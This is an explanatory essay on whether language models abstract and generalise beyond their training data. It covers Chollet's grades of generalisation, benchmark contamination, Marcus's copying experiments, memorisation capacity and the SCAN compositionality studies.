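# Can language models abstract and generalise beyond their training data, and do they keep making the same errors?

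## What abstraction and generalisation mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, estimating how likely each possible next piece is and then picking one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models learn mostly from huge collections of human writing, and researchers disagree about what they learn from it. Some think a model stores and recombines patterns from its training text, so it fails when a task is really new, and later versions keep failing in the same way. Others think a model learns general rules in training, and that most reported failures come from badly built tests or soon disappear. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people on either side use the words "abstraction" and "generalisation" to mean different things.

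### How a model comes by its answers

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model receives these instead of letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry".

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of learning. The network predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats across a large body of text. The training distribution is the range of texts and tasks in a model's training, weighted by how often each kind occurs. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in that range or very rare in it.

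Because companies keep their training data private, outsiders usually cannot check which inputs those are and rely on proxies instead. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counted 684,596 public GitHub repositories labelled with the programming language Python and 11 labelled with Shakespeare, a joke language whose programs read like stage plays. This makes it very likely that a model has seen little Shakespeare code, but it doesn't show that the model has seen none.

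After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, developers usually start with curated examples of step-by-step reasoning, then use reinforcement learning in formal fields, where a program can verify the answer. Work on improving models increasingly focuses on this later training, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This affects any claim about novelty, because a problem the model practised on during reinforcement learning belongs to its training distribution even if nobody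 ever published it.

Models can also learn a task from their input alone, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Gendron, Bao and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, used puzzles like one in which [8, 2, 9, 4, 1, 7] becomes [9, 4, 8, 2, 1, 7], and [5, 7, 3, 4, 9, 2, 0] becomes [3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 2, 0]. The solver must then work out what [4, 3, 2, 8, 9, 6, 7, 1] becomes. The first two numbers change places with the next two, so the answer is [2, 8, 4, 3, 9, 6, 7, 1]. A solver has to notice from a few examples that the digits themselves are irrelevant.

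### A table and a rule

Abstraction is forming a rule or concept that holds across cases whose surface details differ. Generalisation is performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. Because abstraction happens inside a system and we observe only its outputs, generalisation is only evidence of abstraction, and sometimes weak evidence.

Two programs can add correctly in different ways. There are 900 three-digit numbers, and therefore 810,000 sums of two of them (counting 345 + 678 and 678 + 345 separately). One program could store all 810,000 answers in a table and look them up. Another could carry, as children learn to do at school. For 345 + 678, it would add 5 and 8, write 3 and carry 1; add 4, 7 and the carried 1, write 2 and carry 1; then add 3, 6 and the carried 1 to get 10, which makes the answer 1,023. Both programs would score 100 per cent on any test of three-digit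 sums, so no such test could tell them apart.

The table has no entry for 4,345 + 2,678. The carrying program repeats its earlier steps and then adds one more column, 4 + 2 + 1, which gives 7,023.

Real systems are less clear-cut than either program. A table with only 600,000 of the entries would score about 74 per cent on a random sample of three-digit sums, and testing it on sums outside its training data would reveal the gaps. A program that carries correctly across three columns but cannot handle a fourth would pass the same test. The carrying procedure also contains a small memorised table, the hundred sums of two single digits. So the interesting question about a language model is almost always how wide a range of problems it can solve by combining memorised pieces, not whether it has memorised anything.

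Philosophers have long known about the general problem, which *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) traces to Ned Block. He argued that a system could produce human-like outputs with no genuine cognitive processing behind them. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a giant lookup table of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a new case, while a network with a general algorithm is competent even if no human has ever added that way. Competence on this view does not depend on resemblance to people, and how networks actually add is an experimental question.

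In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately built something close to the lookup table. They pretrained dozens of small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test questions and solutions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored near the baseline, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the ceiling. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell to almost zero (at most 0.04 per cent in the runs they tabulate). The result shows that a model can get a near-perfect score without generalising at all. However, these models had at most 344 million parameters and could not do competition mathematics without the copies, so the result does not show that far larger models get their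 scores in the same way.

### Chollet's grades of generalisation

Passing from three-digit to four-digit sums is a modest step. Being able to add, and then working out from a few examples how to add in a number system one has never met, is a much larger one. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a scale for such steps that much of the later debate takes for granted. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and graded it:

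- Local generalisation, or robustness, is handling new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after dense sampling of examples. A program that has seen many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and sorts new ones correctly has this much.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. One of his examples is a robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee.
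- Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything that came before, across a wide range of domains. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except living things, and he thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad grade.

Chollet placed systems that do not generalise at all below all of these, and his example is a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness. Such an algorithm faces no uncertainty about the next list, so in his sense it has nothing to generalise to. The same must be true of the carrying procedure. Whoever or whatever worked out the procedure from limited examples did the generalising, and that may be the programmer. Chollet therefore distinguishes handling situations new to the system from handling situations new to both the system and its developer. A benchmark cannot test the latter if the developer knows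 its tasks in advance, because the developer can build the solution in.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much practice it had and how hard the generalisation was. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He argued that skill by itself proves little, because a system with unlimited training data can reach any level of it. We infer general intelligence when a person plays chess well because people have no other way to get good at it, but that inference doesn't hold for a machine. Chollet published a set of grid puzzles to measure efficiency directly, and today's ARC-AGI tests grew out of it.

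*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself disclaimed any "one true" definition. His definition also fits language models a little awkwardly. In his formal scheme, an "intelligent system" generates "skill programs". When a neural network learns a game, the training algorithm counts as the intelligent system and the finished network as only a skill program. But a finished language model still learns tasks from its input, so it arguably fills both roles.

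A system can learn an abstract rule without learning it efficiently, which matters for the dispute about abstraction. One that needed a billion worked sums to learn the rule for carrying in addition would be a very poor learner by Chollet's measure, but it would still have the rule.

### Why interpolation is the wrong test

Sceptics often say that neural networks interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. A standard way to make this precise is to treat each example as a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched round a set of pins. Handling a new case counts as interpolation if the case lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

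Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that almost everything counts as extrapolation under this definition. They start from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of *N* earlier ones if *N* is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost surely outside if it is smaller. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and a small colour photograph has some 3,000 dimensions. Real images behaved similarly. When they used 10 of the 512 dimensions of an image network's internal representations, between 90 and 95 per cent of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions the share was 14 per cent for one standard dataset, 1 per cent for another and zero for a third. Networks still classify such images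 very well, so if they are nearly always extrapolating, extrapolation cannot be what makes them fail.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it uses, and most test cases did lie inside the hull in that smaller space. So whether a network interpolates depends on which space the hull is drawn in. Even so, he concluded that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

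The addition example shows the same thing in only two dimensions. If we plot each sum as a point on a plane, with one number along each axis, the three-digit sums fill a square. A table that lacks 347 + 512 fails at that point, well inside the square, while the carrying procedure succeeds at 4,345 + 2,678, far outside it. To predict what a system will do on a case, we need to know what the system computes as well as where the case lies relative to the training data.

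### Contamination

Testing a language model is also difficult because the questions may not be new to it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. The usual filters search for identical strings of words and can miss close copies, so *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from the questions.

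*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates contamination with two students who both score 92 per cent, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key. It extends the term to cover five ways an answer can reach a model improperly. First, the question itself may have been in the training data, which is the only one of the five that keeping the test secret prevents. Second, the source behind the question may have been there, as when a private medical test draws on published case reports. Third, the outcome the model is asked to predict may have become public before training ended, so the model can recall it instead of forecasting it. Fourth, the question may be new but follow a template so common in training that the model can fill it in. Fifth, a model with access to tools may find the answer during the test, in a stray file or on the web.

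The worn template differs from the other items on that list because no test question has leaked. In Chollet's terms, the model has generalised locally, and its score doesn't show whether it could generalise further. Researchers check this with a perturbation test, which changes details of a problem (names, numbers, an irrelevant clause) but keeps its logic and difficulty the same. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to choose the changes in advance and publish the scores on both versions. They would treat a gap larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on the template.

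### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but a model can also look worse than it is. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a subject does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a student who panics can perform badly despite having it. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost exclusively to explain success without competence, and too readily treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks competence.

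Some causes of misleading failure are specific to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* compares miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, because the model receives text in chunks rather than as individual letters. The form of the question can also interfere. When asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, a model may choose wrongly even though it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. A reasoning model that fails when limited to a few intermediate steps may solve the same problem when allowed more, much as a person may need pen and paper.

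Comparisons with people can also mislead if the people get more help than the models. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which humans beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Sometimes the scoring is at fault. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and here also scored its answers, gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70 per cent. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of the original tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to repair, could reject correct repairs. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, but a later audit of 138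 of those 500 still found faults.

Any failure could be excused by blaming some obstacle other than a missing ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single failure does not prove a capacity absent and that a single success does not prove it present, which is true but not much help on its own. A stricter rule is that anyone who blames an obstacle must remove it, still test the same ability, and see whether the score recovers. For example, a test of whether a model can add could allow more room for intermediate steps, but not a hint that explains how to carry, because carrying is part of the ability being tested.

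### Three claims inside one

A common complaint about language models is that they only match patterns, so every new version makes the same mistakes and progress has stalled. These are three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that language models cannot abstract. It concerns what a network learns in training, and the evidence for or against it comes from testing models on out-of-distribution cases and examining their internal computations.

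Another claim is that newer models repeat the systematic errors of older ones. A systematic error is a wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time it gets the same question, rather than a mistake that varies from run to run. Models could share such errors even if they abstract well, for instance because successive versions use the same tokeniser or learn from texts containing the same misconception. They could also lose these errors without abstracting, if developers kept adding the missing answers to the training data.

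The remaining claim is that models have an error floor, a level below which their error rates do not fall however much models, data or computing power grow. This claim is also independent of abstraction. A developer could eliminate errors on sums of two four-digit numbers by adding 81 million entries to the addition table, without giving the system any rule. A program that carries digits flawlessly would never score above 97 per cent on a test if 3 per cent of the answers in its key were wrong.

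## The view that models match patterns and do not abstract

The best-known argument that neural networks cannot abstract comes from a 1980s debate about the human mind. Many psychologists at the time were taking up connectionism, the idea that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections between them and doesn't need stored symbols or rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. Someone who can think that John loves Mary, for instance, can also think that Mary loves John.

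This is easy to explain if a thought has parts, as a sentence does. A mind that has "John", "Mary" and "loves", with one slot for the lover and another for the loved, can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by swapping the names. A network could instead have a separate unit for each thought, and nothing about networks as such would stop it from having one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind works on structured symbols. They thought that if the brain is a connectionist network, the network is only the hardware that the symbolic system runs on.

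Their argument is about what a network's design guarantees, and it doesn't rule out a network learning to be systematic. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later trained a network that they argued was systematic.

### Marcus's copying experiment

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, looked for a rule that people learn easily and that popular networks of the time could not learn. Suppose 1010 becomes 1010, 0100 becomes 0100, 1110 becomes 1110 and 0000 becomes 0000. Asked what 1111 becomes, almost everyone copies all four digits and says 1111. But every example ends in 0, so the examples fit equally well with a rule that copies the first three digits and then writes 0, which would turn 1111 into 1110.

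In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) gave a longer version of this problem to a network with ten input units, ten output units and ten "hidden" units in between. Each input and output unit stood for one digit of a binary number. When he trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy them. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. It failed to copy odd numbers because it still wrote 0 as the last digit. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

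The explanation lies in backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a network's connections after each error. For a connection that leads into an output unit, the adjustment is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at that output unit × activation of the sending unit

The error signal for an output unit depends only on that unit's output and its target. In Marcus's training set the correct last digit was always 0, so the algorithm pushed the last output unit towards 0 whatever the input was. The other nine output units were learning to copy, but their targets and errors do not appear in the formula for the tenth. Although all ten share the hidden units, Marcus argued that this isn't enough for the tenth to learn to copy, because each output unit must still learn its own weights for the signals from the hidden units.

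The input side has a similar problem. The last input unit was 0 in every example, and the change to each connection's weight is multiplied by the input unit's activation, so the connections from that unit kept their random starting weights.

The network had therefore learned nine copying tasks and one constant. People seem to learn a single rule over a variable instead: for any *x*, the output is *x*. This rule works the same way for values of *x* they have never met. The network's inference differed from the one people make, but Marcus added that it was perfectly reasonable given the training data, in which the last digit was never 1.

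People have had far more experience than a small network, but Marcus argued that this does not explain the difference between them. He trained another kind of network, which reads one word at a time, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People continue with "blicket", but the network either predicted a word it already knew, such as "rose", or predicted nothing with any confidence. For the same mathematical reason, training on 999 words would not help with the thousandth.

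The network also failed when it had been trained on the missing item in another task. Marcus first trained the ten-digit network to copy both odd and even numbers, then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers. It could not reverse the odd ones. People make this kind of transfer easily. After seeing that W X H becomes H X W, they will turn S O C into C O S, even though the examples contained none of those letters.

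Even babies appear to do something similar. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to "sentences" such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The babies then heard sentences made of new syllables, and they listened longer to those that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than to those that kept it ("wo fe wo").

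### What the experiment leaves open

Marcus showed that one common kind of network, trained in the usual way, did not learn to copy as people do, but in the book he rejected the claim that networks can never represent rules. His simplest counterexample is a network with one input unit and one output unit that represents a whole number as a level of activation and copies any number if the connection between the units has a weight of 1. Another design feeds the digits one at a time through the same connection, so that whatever works for the first digit works for the last. Marcus accepted that this would succeed too, but he said that it has the instruction "copy each digit" built in, and that it therefore carries out symbol manipulation and is not an alternative to it.

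Today's language models are transformers, a kind of network that, like the digit-by-digit one, applies the same weights at every position in a text. It also has a mechanism called attention, which can carry information from an earlier position to a later one. A transformer therefore has no separate, untrained connection for the last digit, so Marcus's argument does not apply to it directly. It may still fail to learn the general rule, because it also receives information about each token's position and could learn to treat the last position as a special case.

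Whether a network generalises also depends on how its inputs are encoded. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) tested whether networks could learn to recognise inputs whose two parts are identical. The networks could partly generalise beyond the training set when each symbol was a pattern spread over shared units, but not when each symbol had its own unit. Marcus had anticipated in 1998 that spreading symbols over shared units might help, but he doubted that it would work in general, because a new item will often have some feature that was absent from the training data. Language models partly avoid this problem because a tokeniser splits an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into familiar fragments.

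If a transformer does learn to copy anything, Marcus could say that it has come to implement a symbolic rule. This would leave his theory of the human mind intact, but he would be conceding that a trained network can form an abstract rule, which is the point at issue here. In 1998 he made the stronger claim that only a system with symbolic machinery built in from the start can extend such rules to new items. Whether attention counts as such machinery depends partly on how the term is defined, but researchers can test whether a given model applies the same procedure to familiar and unfamiliar items.

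### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet's argument applies however a network is built. If unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill, a model's fluency in Python is little evidence of its intelligence until we know how well it handles a programming language it has seen almost no examples of.

This is a strong argument against treating an exam score as proof of intelligence. But it gives no reason to conclude that a skilled model lacks intelligence, as sceptics sometimes do, since even a very inefficient learner may have learned a general rule.

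Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a claim that people often confuse with these. She coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for systems that produce likely text without understanding it. In an interview in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that we imagine a mind behind a chatbot's words because people draw on context and knowledge when they speak, but that no such mind exists. She may be right, but a test of addition could not show whether she is. A pocket calculator carries digits correctly without a mind, so her claim has little bearing on how far language models generalise.

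### How Marcus answers the successes of 2026

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI. According to a column in Infobae, he told the Spanish science communicator Gustavo Entrala in November 2026 that developers have adopted this approach since late 2023, surrounding their models with conventional programming while letting the public believe that they only make the models bigger. He blames the egos of people who committed themselves entirely to neural networks, and money, because a simple story attracts investors more easily.

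This view has some merit. According to the Infobae column, OpenAI wanted a model in 2024 to answer in an exact format every time. Training alone got it to 93 per cent on the company's test, and it reached 100 per cent only when engineers added a programmed rule that blocked any other format. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code in March 2026, researchers estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request for an action and the program carries it out.

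But counting lines of code is a poor way to tell which part of a system does the abstracting. Most of a harness deals with permissions, tools and memory and contains no rules about the subject of the task. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model because the model no longer needs them. The column also cites results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where the best score with the same minimal harness rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 81.2 per cent in November. The software around the model can't explain that rise, although the same models score higher still with harnesses fitted to them.

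Marcus also calls the added software "patches" and says the field has to start again from scratch. This is slightly at odds with his claim that the software vindicates him. The claims are consistent only if he means that companies have found the right ingredients but combined them badly.

A small experiment supports the milder claim that symbols help. Case and Danger (2026) wrote a program with no neural network that solved 13 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. They report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that combining it with a leading neural entry in the ARC contest worked better than either alone. But contest entries have to run on limited hardware, so this is weak evidence of what a much larger network could do unaided.

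Marcus faced a harder case on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed general intelligence. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likened the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov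 in 1997, an astonishing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

Some of his supporting details were wrong or are now out of date. He called the proof "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge soon admitted this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

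The division of labour is also less clear than Marcus suggests. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that sells Claude, so he is not a neutral witness, but the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who does not work there, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Lean's literal, rule-bound checker with "fuzzy and statistical" AI models. The checker made the result trustworthy, and it can make trial and error effective by rejecting bad steps, but it does not propose the next step in a proof. Marcus's better point is that success in a field with a perfect checker may not carry over to fields without one.

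### What the view predicts

If models match patterns and do not abstract, they should do worse on altered versions of familiar problems. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested this with puzzles in which a string such as "abcd" becomes "abce" and the solver applies the same change to another string. They then reordered the alphabet. If *b* and *u* are swapped, for instance, the letter after *t* is *b*, so "qrst" should become "qrsb". People still did well, while the GPT models they tested did worse, as Science News reported in *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* in early 2024. Marcus's experiments suggest more specifically that practice with one reordered alphabet should fix a model's errors on that alphabet but not on the next one.

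If this view is right, models should succeed on new tasks only where people have supplied the missing structure in software, or where training included extensive practice on similar tasks. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the software explanation. A sceptic can still use Chollet's argument and say that developers achieved the improvement by training on many similar games. That may be true, but it needs evidence about the training. Without that evidence, a sceptic could explain away any success this way, and the view would no longer predict anything.

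This view predicts that later models will stop making published errors one by one, because developers can remove any particular error by training on it, but will keep failing on new variants of the same kind. A newer model that corrects last year's well-known errors is therefore not evidence against the view unless it also solves variants written after its training ended, with the same plain software around it.

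## The view that models learn general rules

A language model is far too small to store all of its training text. People who think that models learn general rules see this as a large part of the reason they do, because one rule can replace many stored answers. They also point to how much models can now do. In a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they ranked the evidence in three levels: ordinary conversation, then olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, then revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that leading models had reached the first two.

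This won't persuade a sceptic who accepts François Chollet's argument that enough practice can produce any level of skill. The argument from limited room is more useful here because it concerns how practice changes a network.

### More text than a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no rule to learn, so the models could predict the strings only by memorising them. As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in much smaller transformers, so the figure depends on the set-up.

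Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold only about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

A rule can take up much less space in a model than a table of answers. Storing all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, at 11 bits per answer, would take about 2.5 million parameters. Storing the sums of four-digit numbers would take more than 300 million. The procedure for adding with carrying takes the same small amount of space however long the numbers are.

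Real text contains patterns as well as details, so the team needed a way to separate the two. They compared each model with a larger reference model trained on more text, and counted as memorised only the advantage that the smaller model had on a particular passage:

memorised bits = log₂(model's probability for the passage ÷ reference model's probability), or zero if that is negative

If the reference model gives a phrase a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the smaller model gives it 1 in 4, the smaller model has memorised 8 bits. When the training text was short, the models memorised a lot of it. Once the text held more information than the models had room for, memorisation fell and the models got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues concluded that the models had begun to learn reusable patterns. Their measure is slightly biased towards that conclusion, because it counts a famous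 poem that both models can recite as general knowledge.

### Why variety matters more than volume

A model doesn't have room to store everything, but that doesn't explain why it would find the right rule. It could keep crude statistics instead, such as the fact that two three-digit numbers add up to a number with three or four digits. The usual reply is that crude statistics predict badly. *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2026), an analysis of a 2023 interview, quotes Sutskever making this argument: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". The essay *scaling hypothesis* adds that networks learn superficial or memorised things from small data, and that only problems that are "hard & rich enough" force them into "true learning".

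Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested that condition with small transformers. In one of their tasks, a network received a series of balls drawn from one of several urns, each with its own mix of types, and had to predict the next ball. A network could memorise the urns used in training and work out which of them the balls came from. Or it could use a rule that works for any urn:

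probability of a type = (times it has come up + 1) ÷ (balls drawn + number of types)

With eight types and twelve draws, four of them red, the rule gives red a probability of 5/20, or one quarter.

Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorised them, while networks trained on many behaved as if they were using the rule. The same happened in two other kinds of task. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because every extra urn makes memorising more complicated while the rule stays the same.

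But they also found that more training can undo generalisation. With an intermediate number of urns, networks first followed the rule and later switched to memorising, which fits the training urns better. So the argument from compression is a reason to expect rules when the data becomes more varied, but not when a developer trains for longer on the same data.

It is also unclear whether models learn rules because they lack room to memorise. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer and found that its memorising and generalising parts are largely independent. On their account, the outcome depends on which part learns faster, and more varied tasks slow the memorising part down. If room were the only factor, a larger model trained on the same data would be less likely to learn rules, but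 if learning speed decides the outcome, size might matter less than the variety of the training.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers should also favour general rules. Suppose a program generates a new sum each time and rewards a model for the right total. Recalling a total is rewarded only when the same sum comes up again, while carrying is rewarded every time, so training strengthens carrying. However, if the program never generates numbers with more than three digits, a procedure that fails at the fourth column is rewarded just as much. Rewards of this kind favour procedures that work across the range of practice problems, but do not guarantee that they work outside it.

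### Learning to combine commands

These arguments make it likely that models learn general rules, but they don't show that a network can learn the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, which let anyone who understands the parts of a thought recombine them. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a test of this called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to turn each one into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. They tested recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and were then standard in machine translation.

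The best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right when they were chosen at random. One network still got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of the commands, so it was certainly not using a lookup table. The networks were then taught "jump" only on its own, alongside "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network got only 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right, whereas a person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean will understand "jump twice" at once.

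Lake and Baroni conceded that this test may be unfair, because nothing in the training showed that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. So they added some combined "jump" commands to the training. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3 per cent of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. It was generalising, but gradually, unlike someone who had worked out what "twice" does to any verb. Some errors were very strange. In a similar test with "turn left", one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

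Six years later, Lake and Baroni changed the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. The network received some examples in each language and had to interpret new phrases. In the test language, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating the previous circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. Because a word's meaning changed from one language to the next, memorising meanings did not help, and the network had to learn to work them out from the examples.

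The researchers then gave 25 people and the network the same test in a language absent from the training data. People got 80.7 per cent right and the network 82.4 per cent. The similar scores are less impressive because the training deliberately included human-like mistakes at roughly the rate people made them. A better sign of generalisation is that the best of ten training runs produced a network whose most probable answers were all correct.

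The clearest evidence comes from SCAN. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong. After training in which the meanings of words kept changing, the error rate was 0.22 per cent. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect in networks trained over many tasks, which could combine colours and animals in ways their examples had not shown.

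This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn in part. They were right that a network's basic design does not guarantee systematic thought, as the transformer with ordinary training shows. But a network can acquire the ability through training, without built-in symbols, so the lack of a guarantee in its design is a poor reason to think that the mind must work by processing symbols. Their question of why people are so reliably systematic remains open. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may improve with practice, though they accept that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

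The trained network also failed completely when SCAN required longer outputs than those in its training, and when another test used new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that it could handle new items as long as the whole task resembled its training tasks. In Chollet's terms, it had generalised locally, but over whole tasks instead of single questions. How far this applies to large language models depends on how varied their training is, and it is far more varied than a set of miniature grammars.

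### From logic puzzles to ordinary questions

If a model learns a rule of reasoning from abstract puzzles, it should be able to use the rule on questions about the world. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tried this with three kinds of reasoning:

- For deduction, which draws conclusions from given rules, the model had to find truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas.
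- For induction, which finds a rule from cases, it had to continue a number sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The steps repeat (double, subtract 4, double, add 3), so the next number is 106.
- For abduction, which looks for an explanation, it had to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true.

None of the puzzles required knowledge of the world. Two larger models wrote solutions to about 16,000 of them, and the team trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 8 billion parameters, to produce similar solutions. They tried four training methods and trained models on each kind of reasoning alone and on all three together. Then they tested the models on five sets of questions in ordinary English, including detective stories, claims to check and logic problems.

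The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 14.60 points. That figure comes from a single test, judging explanations, on which a Llama model trained on abduction rose from 48.60 to 63.20 per cent. Average gains were much smaller. With solutions written by the larger Llama model, training on deduction gave the best results, raising the Llama average from 55.4 to 58.7 per cent and the Qwen average from 68.4 to 70.1. Across all 32 combinations that used those solutions, the average rose in 15 and fell in 17. The Llama model got worse at the detective stories in all 16 of its combinations.

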